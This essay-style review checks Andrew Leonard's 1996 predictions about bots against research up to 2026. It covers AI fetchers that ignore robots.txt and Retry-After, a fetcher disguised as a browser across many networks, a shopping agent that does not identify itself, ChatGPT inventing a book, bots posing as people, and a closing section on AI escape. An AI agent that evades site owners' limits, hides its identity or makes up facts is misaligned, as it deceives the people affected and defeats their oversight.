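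Dena had the opposite complaint from Stern, that the book left too much out. She taught the history of bots and, after starting the book, decided to add daemons, which she hadn't known about. But she also wanted the book to cover Alicebot, a conversational program that Richard Wallace began in 1995 and that hundreds of people had since used to make their own bots. Her other omissions were interactive drama, such as Carnegie Mellon's Oz Project, text adventures like Zork, and mechanical automata going back to Vaucanson's duck of 1739.

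Dena hadn't finished the book when she wrote this, and Alicebot was only two years old when the book came out, so that omission is easy to forgive. The omission of text adventures is harder to excuse, because if the Wumpus belongs in the history of bots, it is hard to see why the characters in Zork don't. Dena listed more than a dozen ways to frame that history, including programming, literature and the wish to create other beings, and each would produce a different set of ancestors.

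Other scholars have read Leonard's writing as a record of the 1990s. Plummer-Fernandez uses the 1996 article to show how people came to credit programs with personality and feelings, and sees "myth-making" in it. He imagines Leonard writing partly as an observer and partly as someone who had talked to these programs and found personality in their replies. He doesn't dismiss the myth, though. He argues that people who treat a piece of software and a fictional character as a single thing have arguably made something new, and the artists he studies do this on purpose.

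Carlon (2022), in *Bots as more than human?*, also draws on the article. She opens with Leonard's line "The future of cyberspace belongs to bots" and returns to it near the end, adding that the future belongs to humans too. She argues that designers have concentrated on making bots pass as human and neglected other possibilities, such as the Japanese "character bots" on Twitter that speak as figures from anime and video games. Leonard had already met something similar in Newt, which had a bat face and was hardly meant to pass as human. Carlon quotes Newt's weary reply to a question about the meaning of life.

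In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) make the most serious criticism of Leonard's wide definition. They call the book one of the pioneering early works but also "an excellent example of the lack of clarity" in the term "bot". Leonard's "bot kingdom" includes web scrapers, crawlers, indexers, chatbots and the characters in MUDs, which work in different ways and are now studied by separate communities of scholars.

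Gorwa and Guilbeault wrote while legislators were pressing Facebook and Twitter to act against accounts that manipulated elections, and they show how the confusion can mislead. Security and hosting companies had estimated that bots produced more than half of all web traffic, and researchers sometimes cited that figure in work on social media. But those bots were crawlers and similar programs, which don't post on social platforms. Counting or regulating political bots requires a much narrower term.

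Leonard caused only a little of this confusion. In the 2000s, security researchers began to call a computer hijacked by malware a "bot", and later writers applied the word to automated Twitter accounts. Leonard also distinguished his types of bot by where they operated. Gorwa and Guilbeault's own typology starts with web crawlers and chatbots, which he had covered, and then moves on to newer kinds. Their categories are better for measurement because they consider separately how a program is built, what it does and what people use it for.

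The book's breadth is more useful than harmful to a historian. People in the 1990s called all these programs bots, and some programmers worked on more than one kind. Plummer-Fernandez reports, citing a Wikipedia article, that Mauldin built the Lycos spider with code from Julia. If that is right, a history limited to chatbots or to search engines might miss the connection. If Leonard had strictly required bots to have personalities, he would also have left out cancelbots, and with them the attack that Brown and Duguid took from the book.

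None of this justifies including the Wumpus, which affected only the person playing the game. Cancelbots, spiders, guard bots and Julia ran unattended on networks that other people were using, so those people had to argue about what the programs should be allowed to do.

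## How the predictions compare with the record to December 2026

Thirty years after the Wired article, there is enough of a record to check six of its predictions. Stern's 1999 complaint that bots were too young for anyone to draw trends from them no longer holds. Leonard made three of the predictions: bots would pose as people and push political causes, commerce would erode the voluntary rules for web spiders, and bots would go on evolving as species. The other three came from people he quoted or reported, and he didn't believe everything they predicted.

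### Talking to programs and sending them on errands

Unnamed "bot experts" told Leonard that every bot would one day have a chatterbot interface. Users would tell their programs what to do, and the programs would either "hop to it or spit in your face." He described errands such as finding the best price on a CD, getting flowers for mom, and keeping up with events in Mozambique as part of the digital hype. He responded to the hype with "But not necessarily" and listed bots that had run amok.

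This prediction has come true, including the part about errands. People now instruct chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT in ordinary sentences. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which requests for information grew from 14 to 24 percent of ChatGPT messages in a year. To answer such a request, the software may search the web, fetch pages and write up what it finds. Other agents shop for their users. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a federal appeals court in August 2026 vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its customers' accounts. The dispute centered on the developer's decision not to have the agent identify itself as an agent.

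An assistant given the Mozambique errand may still answer from an outdated page. Chen and colleagues changed pages on websites they controlled and measured how long each service's answers took to reflect the changes. OpenAI's service took about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's took a day or more. The delays occur because all three services answer some questions from stored copies of pages, and they don't tell the user how old the copies are.

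In *ChatGPT and Me*, an essay for the online magazine InsideHook, Leonard describes asking ChatGPT about the technology reporter Andrew Leonard. It produced three generally accurate paragraphs, which he thought it had copied from his Wikipedia page, online bios and appraisals of his work. Then it credited him with two books, *Bots* and *The Tennessean's Guide to Country Living*. As far as he could tell from Google and Amazon, the second doesn't exist. When he pointed this out, the program apologized, which was neither of the responses the bot experts had led him to expect.

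The experts did go too far in saying "all". A web spider still has nobody to talk to.

### Bots that pose as people and push causes

Leonard thought there might be more bots like Serdar Argic, the supposed program behind the anti-Armenian posts on Usenet, as software got better at understanding text. In 1996 he was guessing from very little evidence, and he admitted that few of the claimed sightings had any proof. One reason, he wrote, was that the people behind such bots mixed in posts of their own to mislead bot hunters.

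That prediction was also correct, at least in that such bots exist. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what researchers have found on Twitter: accounts that impersonate real people, accounts that make a cause look more popular than it is, squads of bots for sale, and "cyborgs", which are run jointly by a person and a program. Leonard had described this last trick. By 2018, when Gorwa and Guilbeault complained about Leonard's definition, legislators were already pressing the platforms about automated accounts and elections. In 2025, researchers were criticized for an experiment on Reddit that used accounts run with a language model.

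Leonard didn't really address whether such bots change many minds. The harm he described was that Argic's posts made some newsgroups virtually unreadable for months, which a bot can do without persuading anybody. A crowd of fake people can also make an opinion look common, even if their arguments are bad.

Sun and colleagues, citing research on Twitter, report a side effect that Leonard didn't predict, which is that calling someone a bot has increasingly become a way to dehumanize them.

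### Commerce and the honor system

Leonard's most specific forecast was about spiders. He took the suspicious entries in Cohen's server logs as a hint that money would corrupt robots' behavior, and wondered whether valuable websites would end up behind "digital barbed wire and land mines". The obvious test is whether the companies that now collect web pages for AI obey robots.txt.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, set up two websites whose robots.txt files told AI crawlers to stay out. One file banned all robots, and the other banned AI crawlers by name. Over six months from September 2024, nine AI crawlers visited. Seven obeyed the file, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file but crawled anyway. The ninth, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, visited once and didn't fetch the file. *The Odyssey of robots.txt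 Governance*, by Cui, Zha and colleagues, also reports violations, but compliance by seven of nine crawlers is better than Leonard's dystopia would suggest.

Compliance with robots.txt is worse among programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question. In November 2024 Liu and colleagues prompted these programs to visit their sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products checked robots.txt and stayed out. Of 23 crawlers that other companies ran for add-on apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never fetched the file, and only one both fetched and obeyed it.

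Two years later, OpenAI's fetcher had stopped checking robots.txt too. Chen and colleagues gave each AI service its own tagged web addresses, so that they could trace every request that reached their servers between September and November 2026. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests. The researchers saw no request for the file from OpenAI's fetcher, and none that they could attribute to xAI's. Their robots.txt allowed all crawlers, so no fetcher broke a ban, though a program that never reads the file can't follow its rules. The comparison with 2024 is also slightly inexact, because Liu and colleagues tested the ChatGPT product and these figures come from OpenAI's interface for programmers.

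OpenAI says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to these fetches because a person starts each one. The formal version of Koster's standard, which he helped write in 2022, gives this some support, since it covers automated crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. This reading is also convenient for OpenAI, whose product depends on getting the page.

In 1994, Koster also asked for robots to slow down. Servers can now signal that a program should wait by sending a Retry-After header, but none of the services Chen and colleagues tested acted on it. xAI's fetcher typically sent six requests for one question. The fetchers do seem to avoid the old bug of circling forever between the same two pages. When the researchers set up a loop of redirects, OpenAI's fetcher stopped after one redirect, Anthropic's after nine and xAI's after several dozen.

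The predicted barriers to bots also appeared. Liu and colleagues found that in October 2024 at least 14 percent of the 10,000 most popular websites refused to serve two of Anthropic's crawlers. Hardly any of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, the file sites use to ask bots to stay out.

But Leonard didn't foresee that publishers with content to sell would also use robots.txt to bargain for money. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their explicit restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler. Many belonged to publishers that had just signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, which removed the restrictions from wired.com and other sites.

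The prediction has partly come true. Most of the big companies' bulk crawlers obeyed the rule when Liu and colleagues tested them, and compliance has eroded mainly in a kind of fetching that barely existed when Koster wrote the rule.

### A net that restores its own balance

Leonard sympathized with David Chess's view that the community would do whatever it took to keep the net in balance, but he wondered whether mayhem caused by bots might lead to a central authority.

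He also reported a more practical reassurance from webmasters, that a company with enough bandwidth to do damage would be easy to identify from the server logs and the victim could sue. That is no longer a safe assumption. The requests from xAI's fetcher carry the label of an ordinary web browser and come from more than a thousand networks. When Chen and colleagues looked up a random 100 of them, only 38 came from hosting companies, which an administrator reading the logs might expect to be the source of a robot's requests. The researchers could identify the requests as xAI's only because they had planted the tags.

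People did respond to the AI crawlers, as Chess expected, but much of the effective response came from a few companies that sit between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare, which carries over 16 percent of global internet traffic according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), changed its policy in July 2025. That paper says Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, describes the change more narrowly, saying that Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains whether they want to block, which at least gives them a choice. By October 2026, one large network was blocking AI agents by default on new domains' pages that carry advertising, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*.

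Lawenda measured how much such defaults matter by checking 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for any machine-readable refusal of AI training, usually a line in robots.txt. The share of sites with a refusal ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. He then matched the files against the templates of hosting companies and shop platforms to see who had written them. Company defaults accounted for 78 percent of the Czech refusals, 71 percent of the Slovak ones, and 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries. At least 60 percent of a company's sites had a refusal when the company turned it on by default, compared with at most 2.1 percent when owners had to turn it on themselves.

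The other owners may care but not know how to refuse AI crawlers. Of 203 artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, more than 97 percent wanted some way to block the crawlers, but 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. In a separate sample of artists' websites, 293 used Squarespace, a hosting service with a single button for refusing AI crawlers, and 49 of those had it turned on. Chess's community can't do whatever it takes if most of its members don't know which tools are available.

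European Union law lets anyone mine text they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has refused in an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable notice. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such refusals. These rules give a request not to mine text some legal force in the EU, although courts there still disagree about which forms of refusal count.

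The shift toward central control is easier to see on Reddit, the discussion site. Its volunteer moderators once relied on many independently written bots. One of these, AutoModerator, became an official Reddit tool around 2015 and has since posted more than 600 million comments. Sun and colleagues estimate that it is now roughly ten times as active as all the other bots they identified combined. They think relying on one system makes moderation more consistent but leaves Reddit more exposed if that system fails.

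Whether this refutes Chess depends on what counts as the net balancing itself. AutoModerator began in the community, and moderators still configure it for their own groups. Leonard counted Undernet as a success for self-correction even though a committee and one central program protected its channels, so by his standard AutoModerator would count too. Also, no single authority runs the whole net. I think the prediction was partly right, because the responses did come, but a handful of companies made many of the decisions, which is something like what Leonard had hoped to avoid.

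### Species on Reddit

Leonard's claim that bots form evolving species was mostly a metaphor in 1996. Sun and colleagues tried to measure such evolution in bots active on Reddit from its early years to 2025.

The researchers started with two public lists that rank bots by the "good bot" and "bad bot" replies Reddit users leave under their comments. They included the 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes, collected everything each account had posted, and calculated features such as how fast it replied, how many communities it posted in, how varied its vocabulary was and what it talked about. They then used an algorithm to group the bots by similarity on the 23 most informative features, leaving out AutoModerator because of its size.

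The result was 18 types of bot. Some were defined by a subject, such as gaming, politics or technology, and others by a task, such as moderation, or a behavior, such as posting only when a user called on them. Most types had appeared by 2016, none had disappeared by 2026, and their shares of the bot population barely changed. The total number of bots grew quickly from 2017, peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall at the start of 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced that it would charge for access to the interface that bots use.

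This is a mixed result for Leonard, who wrote that the "numbers and varieties of bots are exploding". On Reddit the varieties held steady and the numbers fell. He also wrote that each upgrade of IRC's software wiped out whole species. Reddit's nearest equivalent came on 1 July 2023, when the charges took effect. Posts by bots starting new discussions fell almost to zero for a while, but every type of bot survived.

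Some later episodes resemble those Leonard described. In late 2020 and early 2021, bots built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, filled a few communities with imitation Reddit conversations. By 2024 those communities had mostly dissolved, and only one, where humans joined in, had grown. Sun and colleagues suggest that new bot societies may form elsewhere, on sites such as Moltbook, where AI agents interact with each other, which would add a fifth habitat to Leonard's four.

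"Species" is too strong a word for groups found this way, though, partly because the types overlap. A standard check compares a bot's average distance from its own group, *a*, with its average distance from the nearest other group, *b*, and calculates (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The 18 types averaged 0.245, which means, very roughly, that a typical bot was three-quarters as far from its own group as from the nearest other group. The researchers chose 18 partly because it gave the most interpretable groups, although a second clustering method produced a similar number with similar members.

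A bigger problem is that posting records don't show descent. Two bots can land in the same group because one programmer copied the other's code or because two strangers wrote programs for the same job. Mauldin knew directly how much code Julia shared with Colin, but nobody has that evidence for the Reddit types. The method also gives each bot one type based on its whole history, so it would miss a change in behavior halfway through.

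The data don't include every bot. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that covert bots probably delete their accounts before they collect ten votes, and that users may no longer recognize a bot that writes with a modern language model. Bots that scrape the site without posting are also missing. The data therefore show a fall since 2022 only in bots that people noticed and mostly liked, and the total number of bots could have risen.

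Leonard's idea seems to have been partly borne out. Bots do sort into lasting kinds that suit their surroundings, which was the ecological half of the idea, but the study offers little evidence for the evolutionary half.

### Escape

Cohen's prediction that bots would break free and breed on the net has the least support of the six. When OpenAI's fetcher skips robots.txt, it follows the company's publicly stated policy, so it hasn't escaped anyone's control. The GPT-2 bots that talked to each other on Reddit were models people had trained on particular communities, and Sun and colleagues report no sign that they bred.

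This evidence does not show that the prediction came true, but it is limited. The studies of web requests and Reddit posts were not designed to detect programs that copy themselves onto other people's machines, and would probably have missed them.

The 1988 worm, already history when Cohen spoke, came nearer to what he had in mind than any of the fetchers or Reddit bots.
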